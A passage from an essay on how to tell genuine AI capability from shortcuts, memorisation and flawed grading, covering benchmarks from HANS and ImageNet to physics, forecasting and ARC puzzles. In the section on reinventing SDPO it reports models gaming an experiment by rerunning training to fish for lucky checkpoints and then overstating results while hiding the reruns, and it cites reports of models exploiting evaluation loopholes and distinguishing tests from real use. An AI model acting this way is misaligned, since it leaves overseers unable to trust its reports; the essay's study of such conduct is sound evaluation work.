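Some drop was inevitable, because 16 right answers are harder to get than one. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 right in only about 61% of families. The actual figure was 86%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in relatively few families. The best models are therefore probably reliable on most of these questions and unreliable on a few.

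The variants test reliability more than they test for shortcuts. They are similar questions that a person would find about equally easy, and Kelly and colleagues did not design them to separate a particular shortcut from the skill. The result still matters under Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, which requires reliable success. A model that counts the mugs correctly three times out of four can count mugs in some sense, but not reliably enough to do it unsupervised.

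The scores are also weak evidence of how often models fail at easy questions in general. The researchers included an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which failure would look absurd. Models would almost certainly score higher on a random sample of easy questions.

Errors in reading the images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text. That makes sense if a model has misread the picture at the start, because more reasoning will not correct the misreading.

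### When the altered question is harder

A sceptic could object to all these tests that the new question was harder, so the drop in score shows nothing about the skill. Hu and Frank (2024) supported this objection with experiments in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*. They took the idea from research on children, who may fail a test because they cannot follow the instructions or remember enough, even if they have the skill being tested.

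Hu and Frank tested the same ability with more and less demanding methods. For example, asking a model which of two sentences is grammatical demands more of it than checking which sentence it gives the higher probability. Models did worse with the more demanding method, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Altering a question in a way that adds such a demand can therefore make a small model seem to lack a skill that a large one has, when they actually differ in how well they handle the format.

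The kind of mistake a system makes can help to show whether it relied on a shortcut or the altered test was just harder. Extra difficulty should usually move its score towards chance, while a shortcut should lead it to the particular wrong answer that the cue suggests. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why models scored below 10% on half of HANS, which is well below chance. Nor does it explain why a network keeps naming the texture, or why an agent skilfully avoids every obstacle but runs past the coin. A drop from 95% to 88% on reworded mathematics problems doesn't reveal such a pattern of errors, and could have many causes.

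Testers can also include questions that have the same added difficulty but on which the rules agree. HANS has sentence pairs for which the overlap rule gives the right answer. MemoReason has reasoning questions whose answers stay the same when the names and numbers change, even though the model reads the same strange document. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on these questions, while all nine did significantly worse on the reasoning questions whose answers changed. The strange text is therefore unlikely to fully explain the drop, unless the questions with changed answers were harder in some other way.

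When a model fails a question about a picture, the first explanation to consider is that it misperceived the picture. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual abilities, models got only 4.6–27.5% of the counting questions right, even as their overall scores improved. A model that cannot count the objects in a picture will fail any question that depends on the number, however well it reasons. One remedy is to also give the same problem in words or symbols, which is possible with the ConceptARC grid puzzles discussed two sections later.

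The most direct control is to give people the altered questions. If people who clearly have the skill also do worse, the alteration has made the task harder. *FlowBench* (2026) tests people and models on the positions of objects in a scene after something has moved. People got 84% right when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer, apparently because they often failed to update the scene in their minds. A similar drop in a model's score would therefore not be enough to show that the model lacks an understanding of space. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on the kinds of question that the study compared, although the model and the people answered different selections of questions.

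Irrelevant numbers mislead people too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of these pupils, 76 used the numbers to work out an age. They could presumably add, and knew that goats don't determine anyone's age, but school had taught them that every problem has an answer and that they should use the numbers given. Language models may subtract the small kiwis for a similar reason. That would still be a fault in a system people rely on, but a different one from being unable to do the arithmetic.

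Human results can also show that a model is unusually sensitive to changes in how a question is presented. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 521 people and three models puzzles that each had between three and eight correct answers, and looked at which answer they chose. Some versions highlighted some squares of a Sudoku or Minesweeper board, or showed the board in mirror image, without changing which answers were correct. These changes strongly affected the models' choices. Highlighting affected people less, and mirroring hardly affected them. People were more influenced by the puzzle they had just solved, which made almost no difference to the models.

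Wang and colleagues counted these shifts only among correct answers, so a benchmark that records only accuracy would have missed them. The shifts suggest that the models solve the puzzles differently from people, but a different method is not necessarily a shortcut.

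## Tests on newly collected data and unanswered questions

To alter a question usefully, a tester has to suspect a particular weakness, for example that a network follows texture or that a language model uses every number it sees. Newly collected questions can expose weaknesses that nobody suspects. The accidental patterns in one dataset seldom all recur in another, so a system that relies on them will tend to score lower on the new data. A model also has no stored answers to new questions. However, a lower score doesn't show what caused it, and a system can still use a cue that the new data shares. This happened with the new language items that volunteers labelled for Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, some of which deliberately followed MNLI's instructions.

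### X-rays from another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They measured how often a network rated a random X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing would score 50%. A network trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York scored 93% on new X-rays from those two institutions and 82% on X-rays from Indiana University.

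The network could use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue for pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. Anyone who rated every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one would have scored 86% without looking at the lungs. When the researchers trained networks to identify the hospital, the networks were right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

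The lower score in Indiana did not prove that the network used this cue, because patients there might have differed or doctors might have diagnosed pneumonia differently. So the researchers selected training X-rays to make pneumonia either equally common at the two hospitals or ten times as common at one. Training with the tenfold difference raised scores on new X-rays from those hospitals but not on those from Indiana, which is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop.

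Zech and colleagues found a significant drop at an outside hospital in only three of their five main comparisons, so success at one new hospital is limited evidence that a network will work at the next. A network's ability to recognise that an X-ray came from Mount Sinai also doesn't help a doctor there, because all the patients are at that hospital.

### Collecting ImageNet again

By 2019, developers had spent years comparing networks on the same ImageNet photographs and keeping the designs that scored best. Some of their progress might have come from fitting those particular photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

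The networks scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Those with the highest old scores tended to lose slightly less. If developers had mainly been fitting the old photographs, the best-scoring networks should have lost the most. The progress was therefore real, although the old scores overstated how well the networks would do on a new set.

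The new photographs were probably harder. The researchers had asked crowd workers whether each photograph showed the object that its label named. When the researchers kept only the photographs that workers accepted most often, the networks did slightly better than on the original test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the original 11.7-point drop to chance in the workers' votes (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Each photograph had only a few votes, so some unclear photographs scored high by luck, and more of these ended up in the new set than in the original. After they corrected for this, 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

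If old scores always predicted new ones, developers could skip collecting new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that old scores often do predict new ones. They compared many models on the usual test and on data that differed from it, such as satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new locations. After they rescaled the percentages to spread out scores near 0% and 100%, the models' new scores plotted against their old ones often lay close to a straight line.

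Such a line predicts which of two models will do better on the shifted data. But it doesn't show that either has the intended skill, because all the models on it may share a shortcut and lose accuracy together. Miller and colleagues also found that the relationship was much weaker for tissue slides from a new hospital and for some artificially corrupted images. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found groups of models in which higher scores on the usual test went with lower scores on shifted data. They argue that earlier studies missed this by mostly examining models that developers had selected for doing well on the usual test.

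### Has the model seen the questions?

The obvious check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did with OLMo. But few developers publish their training data, and a search for matching text can miss a paraphrase or a translation. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4, which was then far ahead of models that small, and the standard search did not find the reworded questions.

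A tester without the training data can look for signs that the model was trained on the test questions. The tester can give the model half a question and check whether it produces the rest word for word, or measure the probability the model assigns to the wording. But a model can assign high probability to an ordinary sentence that wasn't in its training data. It can also have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

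Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) described a more rigorous check in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. The order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not consistently assign that order a higher probability than other orders. If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than almost all shuffled orders, the file was very likely in its training data. This method seldom gives false alarms, but it misses contamination if the training data contained the questions separately or in another order.

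Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked at how easily a model's performance breaks down. They assumed that a small change to a question disrupts a memorised answer more than one the model can work out. They made increasingly large changes to the questions, all of which people would ignore, and recorded the biggest drop in performance from one level of change to the next. The study covered eight models that write code and 19 benchmarks. StarCoder, whose training data included a set of programming problems called APPS, had sensitivity scores of up to 0.8 on some benchmarks, including APPS. QwenCoder's scores stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks.

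Sensitivity was surprisingly low on Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that researchers often suspect has leaked into training data. It was 0.2–0.4, compared with 0.5–0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalising from these bugs instead of remembering them.

High sensitivity, meaning a large drop in performance when a problem is changed, may indicate that a model memorized the original, but it does not prove it. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only lack the knowledge to solve the changed problem. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that does badly on the original problem has little performance to lose, and a model that has seen a famous bug many times may recall the fix despite small changes.

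Writing new questions of the same difficulty is usually more convincing. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The researchers matched these to problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. This matching avoids the main weakness of GSM-Symbolic, whose altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals.

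Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8% in the final version of the paper, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, as contamination would produce, but this relationship explained only about a third of the variation. Even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems, so contamination had inflated their scores but did not fully account for them.

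GSM1k's problems are new but of a familiar kind, so the result shows little about problems of other kinds. A model could also use a shortcut that works on most school word problems, regardless of who wrote them.

### Physics problems without published answers

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for difficult problems from current research whose answers nobody could look up. They collected 50, on topics ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The answers were numbers or sequences that a model was very unlikely to guess.

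The researchers tested five AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to write and run programs. Each agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
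| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Many of the problems were variations on published ones. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which researchers solve by applying known techniques to a new case. A model could therefore have memorised a paper that solved a similar problem. This probably happened often, since the agents did almost as well without web search, even though some problems need formulas that a person would have to look up.

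The mistakes show why remembering a similar paper was not enough. One problem was about a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper had solved the five-dimensional version. When they could search the web, the agents using Gemini and GLM took formulas from that paper without adapting them to four dimensions, and got the wrong answer. To solve the problem, an agent had to work out which parts of the published calculation still applied.

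The researchers cannot entirely rule out a leak of the answers, because some of the experts used AI tools while solving their own problems. But a leak is an unlikely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's score. The researchers marked several more of its answers wrong until the experts checked and found errors in their own solutions. A model that had memorised the experts' answers would have repeated those errors.

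Mistakes in answer keys have affected other physics tests too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers and found faulty evaluations. After re-grading, models scored close to the maximum on leading benchmarks. A low score on a very hard test may therefore result from grading errors as much as from the model's limitations.

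A score of 49 out of 50 is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do research calculations of this kind. The model attempted each problem only once, so its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. The researchers also did not discard problems for being solvable by agents, so the score is closer to a typical success rate than a score on Humanity's First Exam would be. That exam, Google's test of easy questions, left out any original question that five earlier models always got right.

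The test graded only final answers, so it does not show that every step was sound. It also does not measure the ability to choose a worthwhile problem or turn a vague question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, although they admit that their view of agents' "taste" in problems is based on experience and conversations.

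*PHYRD*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), shows that published problems can understate the differences between models. It has 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that ask what would follow if the theoretical conditions changed. Five models solved between 49% and 68% of the published problems. Without looking anything up, they solved between 19% and 74% of the changed ones. The best score was higher on the changed problems, so they were not simply harder, but some models apparently handled the new conditions much better than others.

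### Questions about the future

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI systems (bots) and experienced human forecasters (Pros) on events that have not happened yet, so nobody can have memorised the outcomes. In spring 2026, for example, one question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The two sides answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It chose a team of the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions did not decide which bots were chosen.

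The Pros led the bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was only 0.26 points that summer. Two equally good teams could easily differ by that much by chance, but the result doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. In spring, the margin of error allowed for a true lead of almost 5 points for the Pros or more than 2 for the bots.

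The team results also don't show how much individuals differed. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by about 12 points. A combination of the best bots therefore came close to the Pros, but an ordinary bot may be much worse.

An AI can't have memorised the outcomes in these contests, but it can copy other people's forecasts. A bot that finds betting odds on an event can repeat them and do about as well as the bettors. This objection matters in a dispute over ForecastBench, a separate contest. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, argues in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market when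 it overreacts, whereas a good forecaster can hold steady.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objection can be tested. Organisers could ask about events that have no betting market, or compare each forecast with the market price at the time. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus as evidence that Metaculus's Pros lead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but does not fit the 2026 results.

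Copying the odds may not always be a shortcut in the sense used here, since using the market is sensible if a client just wants the most accurate probability. Copying fails when nobody has yet set odds, which may be when a client most needs a forecast. The contests also leave long-range forecasting largely untested, because the questions in the spring round all had answers within a few months.

### A proof that did not exist

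An open mathematical problem protects against leaked answers better than a physics calculation whose author has kept the answer private, because nobody has a solution that could leak. Chandra and colleagues list several open problems that AI agents solved in 2026, including a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of how connections form at random.

The new proof concerns an infinite grid of points in which each link between neighbours is open with the same probability. Below a critical probability, the open links join only finite groups of points, and above it they form an infinite group. Mathematicians had long expected no infinite group at exactly the critical value, and had proved this for grids in two dimensions and in eleven or more, but not in three. The new proof covers every dimension from two upwards and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each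 step.

A model could have learned the expected answer from textbooks, so stating it correctly would have been no evidence of mathematical ability. The proof was missing, so no model could have copied a complete one from its training data, and the computer check rules out an argument that only looks convincing. The system doesn't have to reason as a mathematician would, because the task requires only a valid proof.

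The result leaves open how often the same system would succeed. People hear much more about the problems that AI solves than about its failed attempts, so a list of successes cannot give a success rate. Testing a system on a fixed set of new problems gives one because the failures are counted too. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported in June that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on one such set, which tested proofs. AI mathematics advanced quickly in the following months, so that figure is probably out of date.

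It is also unclear how much of the work people did. They may choose a promising problem, suggest an approach or stop the system when it goes wrong. Chandra and colleagues report that people with no formal mathematical expertise prompted the agents in some of the successful cases, which limits how much of the mathematics those people could have supplied.

### Reinventing a training method

Research often requires new ideas as well as correct calculations. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with new ideas. The researchers chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper to improve on a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on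 graphics processors and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement when results were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous comparison put the figure at 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Sol's gain also seems to have come from methods it already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Two newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO as its source, but it had searched the provided code for "SDPO". The researchers therefore attribute most of its score to memory. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer models were much better at inventing methods.

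No model that knew about the method matched the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results, and Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper. This suggests that the models had trouble both thinking of the idea and carrying it out. It also shows that contamination does not guarantee a high score on a long practical task.

The experiment tested one invention, so it gives only a rough idea of how well models can do research. It also set a high standard by comparing them with a published success, since many ideas that human researchers try do not lead to one. Still, a misunderstanding of the task probably does not explain the low scores, because both models ran experiments towards the right goal and then reported better results than they had achieved.

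The models did this partly by repeating nearly identical training runs, which let chance make a useless method look good. New questions offer little protection against this, because rerunning exploits the scoring and needs no knowledge of the answers. Sol did not mention the repeated runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. The researchers found the explanation in the transcripts of the models' work, where Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. The problem extends beyond this experiment. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use.

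## Records of how the answer was reached

Owen and Bye learned about the repeated training runs by reading transcripts of the models' work, much as Erlwanger learned about Benny's rules by asking him to explain his answers. Graders can do this systematically by asking a system to state its rule or write out its working, or by logging every action it takes, and then marking that record as well as the answer. With the record, they can distinguish two systems that give the same answer to every question and so get the same score.

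Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a right answer alone does little to show where a method goes wrong. They want graders to check that the written steps are valid and that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. Validity is easier to check. A model's stated method can differ from its real one, as the next section explains, so a written rule or derivation is weaker evidence than a log of actions, which the testing software records regardless of what the model writes.

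### Rules for coloured grids

In 2019 François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to test humanlike reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, and the second grid in each pair is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. When an early version of OpenAI's o3 model solved up to 88% of one set, Chollet called it a breakthrough.

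Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, studied how models get such scores. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles in the same format, with 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked three models from 2025 for the finished grid and the rule in words, then compared the results with answers and rules people had given in an earlier study.

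The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. A "correct-intended" rule fits the example grids and uses the concept the designers had in mind. A "correct-unintended" rule fits the examples without using that concept, and an "incorrect" rule does not fit them.

One puzzle shows a row of coloured squares, and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person's rule was to pick the middle colour. The models received the colours as numbers, which is the usual format in ARC tests. o3 gave the equivalent rule, which was to return the middle item in the list. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. It fits the examples and produced the right answer.

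For example, in the invented row 2, 5, 7, the second smallest number is 5, which is also in the middle. If the row is 7, 2, 5, the middle number is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. With three different numbers in random order, the second smallest is in the middle only a third of the time. The numbers are also arbitrary codes for colours, so numbering the colours differently could break the rule.

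An unintended rule sometimes also gives a wrong answer, which the ordinary score detects. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

The table gives results for the models when they could also write and run short programs.

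| Model | Right answers, grids as numbers | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right answers, grids as images | Intended rules, grids as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When it received numbers, o3 matched people, who saw images and got 73% right. But only about 7% of people's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. If graders had counted only right answers with an intended rule, o3 would have scored at most about 55%.

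The human figure is uncertain because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for about 19% of people's right answers. If the rules behind these answers were unintended or incorrect as often as the others, the overall share would be about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. The earlier study also collected no rules from people who got a puzzle wrong, so nobody knows how often they had the right rule but made a mistake applying it.

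People might also have used tricks with numbers if they had seen numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had treated high scores in this number format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that their own results undermine that inference whatever people would have done. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between o3 and people comes from the format.

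An unintended rule on one puzzle doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, the model's rules fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. The overall proportion of rules in each category hardly changed between runs, so these proportions are better evidence than any single rule. Sorting the rules also required judgement, although pairs of graders working independently agreed on about 85% of them.

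### Right rule, wrong answer

With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 scored 29.2% but described the intended rule in 40.0% of the puzzles, so an evaluator who looked only at its score would have underrated it. The models often got the size of the grid wrong or put an object slightly out of place, and about half of o3's attempts contained such a visual error.

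Format caused a smaller problem with the number grids. Claude scored 60.2% when it could not run programs. This rose to 72.5%, almost the human score, when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format, such as those with extra brackets.

In more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid matched its stated rule, even when both were wrong. They take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable guides to the models' methods. The check does show that the rules usually described the grids the models produced, but a model that found the answer in another way and then wrote a rule to fit it would also pass.

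### Solution hacking

In mathematics and science, the record is usually a derivation. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term "solution hacking" for a solution that reaches the right answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut that bypasses the skill the problem is meant to test. They ask three questions about a suspect solution:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem was designed to test?
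- Does it avoid using the skill, or is it just a different way of using it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

Testing a guess can therefore be legitimate in one solution and a hack in another, depending on whether the solution rules out the alternatives. One problem was to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. A model recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it matched, and stopped. It did not calculate the percentages for thallium carbonate, which is 87% metal, or thallium nitrate, which is 77%. On a similar problem, a model first derived an equation relating the masses, then tried iron, and used the equation to rule out other metals.

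Another problem asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck on the forces, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a short justification. It received full marks, although the problem was meant to test the derivation.

To measure how common this is, the researchers had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts judged 35.2% to be hacks, but this is not an estimate of the usual rate because the sample deliberately included extra solutions that an AI judge had flagged. The researchers used the labels to develop a panel of three AI judges, which then assessed thousands of other solutions. If one of the judges had written a solution, only the other two voted on it, and both had to agree to flag it.

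The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. Weaker models contributed a good deal to the increase. For the strongest current version in each model family, the figures were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

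One explanation is that models need a shortcut only when they cannot derive the answer. The form of the answer also seems to matter, since a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula. The panel flagged 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, compared with 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

The panel agreed with the experts on about 75% of solutions. It missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the true rates are higher than the reported ones, but that holds only if hacks are common enough. If 20 out of 100 solutions were hacks, a panel with these error rates would miss about 8 hacks and wrongly flag about 14 clean solutions, so the reported rate would be too high. The same would be true whenever fewer than about 30% of the solutions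 were hacks.

The error rates may not hold outside the 300 solutions, since that sample included extra flagged solutions. When the researchers corrected for this, using an earlier version of the judge, their estimates rose in all three subjects. So the overall rates may well be too low, but it is risky to assume the same for a particular model with a low rate.

### A ranking that changes

The researchers also calculated each model's derivation-adjusted accuracy, which is the share of questions that it answered correctly without a hack:

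adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − share of right answers that are hacks)

GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the competition and Humanity's Last Exam questions right, and the panel flagged 21.0% of its correct answers. Its adjusted accuracy is 0.481 × 0.79, or 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of right answers flagged as hacks | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
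| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads Kimi-K3 by 1.2 points on accuracy but trails it by 3.7 points after the adjustment. With about 320 questions per model, those gaps amount to only about four and twelve questions. The panel makes enough mistakes that they could account for some of the adjusted gap. The reversal shows that the choice of measure can change a ranking, but it isn't strong evidence that Kimi-K3 is better at deriving answers. Gemini's low share of hacks calls for extra caution because Gemini was one of the judges, so only two judges reviewed its solutions, and both had to agree before the panel could flag one.

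Newer models may behave differently, and the trend is uneven. On a smaller set of questions, hacking became less common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate fell from 50.3% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% with Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

A model may use a shortcut even when it could have derived the answer. To find out how often this happens, the researchers told three models not to use shortcuts and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. The share of right answers reached without a shortcut fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

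This suggests that the models could not have derived most of the answers they had reached by shortcuts. Another explanation is that the instruction made them give up on problems they could solve. That probably happened in physics, where the share of right answers reached without shortcuts fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. But under a milder instruction, the overall share was still only 35.1%, so giving up too easily is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In competition mathematics, however, one version of the instruction raised the share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had apparently been taking shortcuts on some problems they could solve properly.

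### Is searching a skill too?

One of the researchers' main examples of a hack is open to challenge. The problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model reasoned that the primes must all be close to the number's sixth root, about 200,162. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one gave the right product.

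Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. They add that the model verified only that its six primes had the right product. That check was enough, because every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the right six. The solution therefore passes the researchers' third test, since its reasoning establishes the answer.

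The search also took some insight. Trying every possible set of primes would be hopeless, but the sixth root reduced the problem to 35 odd numbers. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate steps that connects the question to the answer. On that view, a solver who chooses where to search and knows when to stop is reasoning.

The method would work on other products of six consecutive primes of about this size, so the solution is good evidence that the model can solve such problems. Kevin's rule of thumb would likewise count as an ability to detect forgeries if it worked on every vase. If the designers wanted to test a particular piece of number theory, the solution is poor evidence that the model has learned it, and they should have chosen numbers that made the search impractical.

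The objection doesn't justify every kind of search. In another of the researchers' examples, a model had to find a formula for a sequence. It calculated the first terms, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, found that multiples of the golden ratio rounded down gave the same numbers, and adopted that formula. The guess was right, but many other formulas produce the same first terms, and the model had not ruled them out. The same method would sometimes produce a wrong formula, and the model would have no way to detect the error.

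### Mistakes in a correct solution

Graders could instead look for false statements in the working, but a solution can avoid the intended skill without containing any. When Ren and colleagues tried an AI model that checked solutions step by step, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were hacks, and it flagged 53% of the clean solutions, mostly because of small slips.

A false step in a solution may make no difference to its argument. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by three leading models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. In 8 of these, the model had corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea it later dropped. In 7, the error was in a side remark, and in another 7 it was a calculation slip that did not affect the answer. Only the remaining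 two lacked a valid argument for their answer.

In one of those two, the model had to predict whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when someone fits a mute to its bridge. It argued that the *amplitude* goes down, and answered "down". The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass, so the model was right by luck.

Two out of 154 is much lower than the shares of hacks above, although the models were similar. The main reason is probably that the two studies looked for different faults. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false because the model had failed to justify it. They would therefore accept a formula that a model recalled correctly, while Ren and colleagues would call it a hack if the problem was meant to test whether the model could derive the formula. They had also removed questions that mainly required recall. A statement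 such as "15% of the right answers had faulty reasoning" means little unless the grader explains what counts as a fault.

Even experts find it hard to identify where a solution goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels that two AI models reached by debating each solution. In 95.6% of cases, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right. When both identified a false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

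Giving an AI grader the reference answer didn't solve this problem. It helped eight AI graders notice errors in solutions with wrong answers, as expected, since those answers didn't match the reference. It showed no sign of helping with the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step. Also, of the 99 questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

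### Agents that pass by cheating

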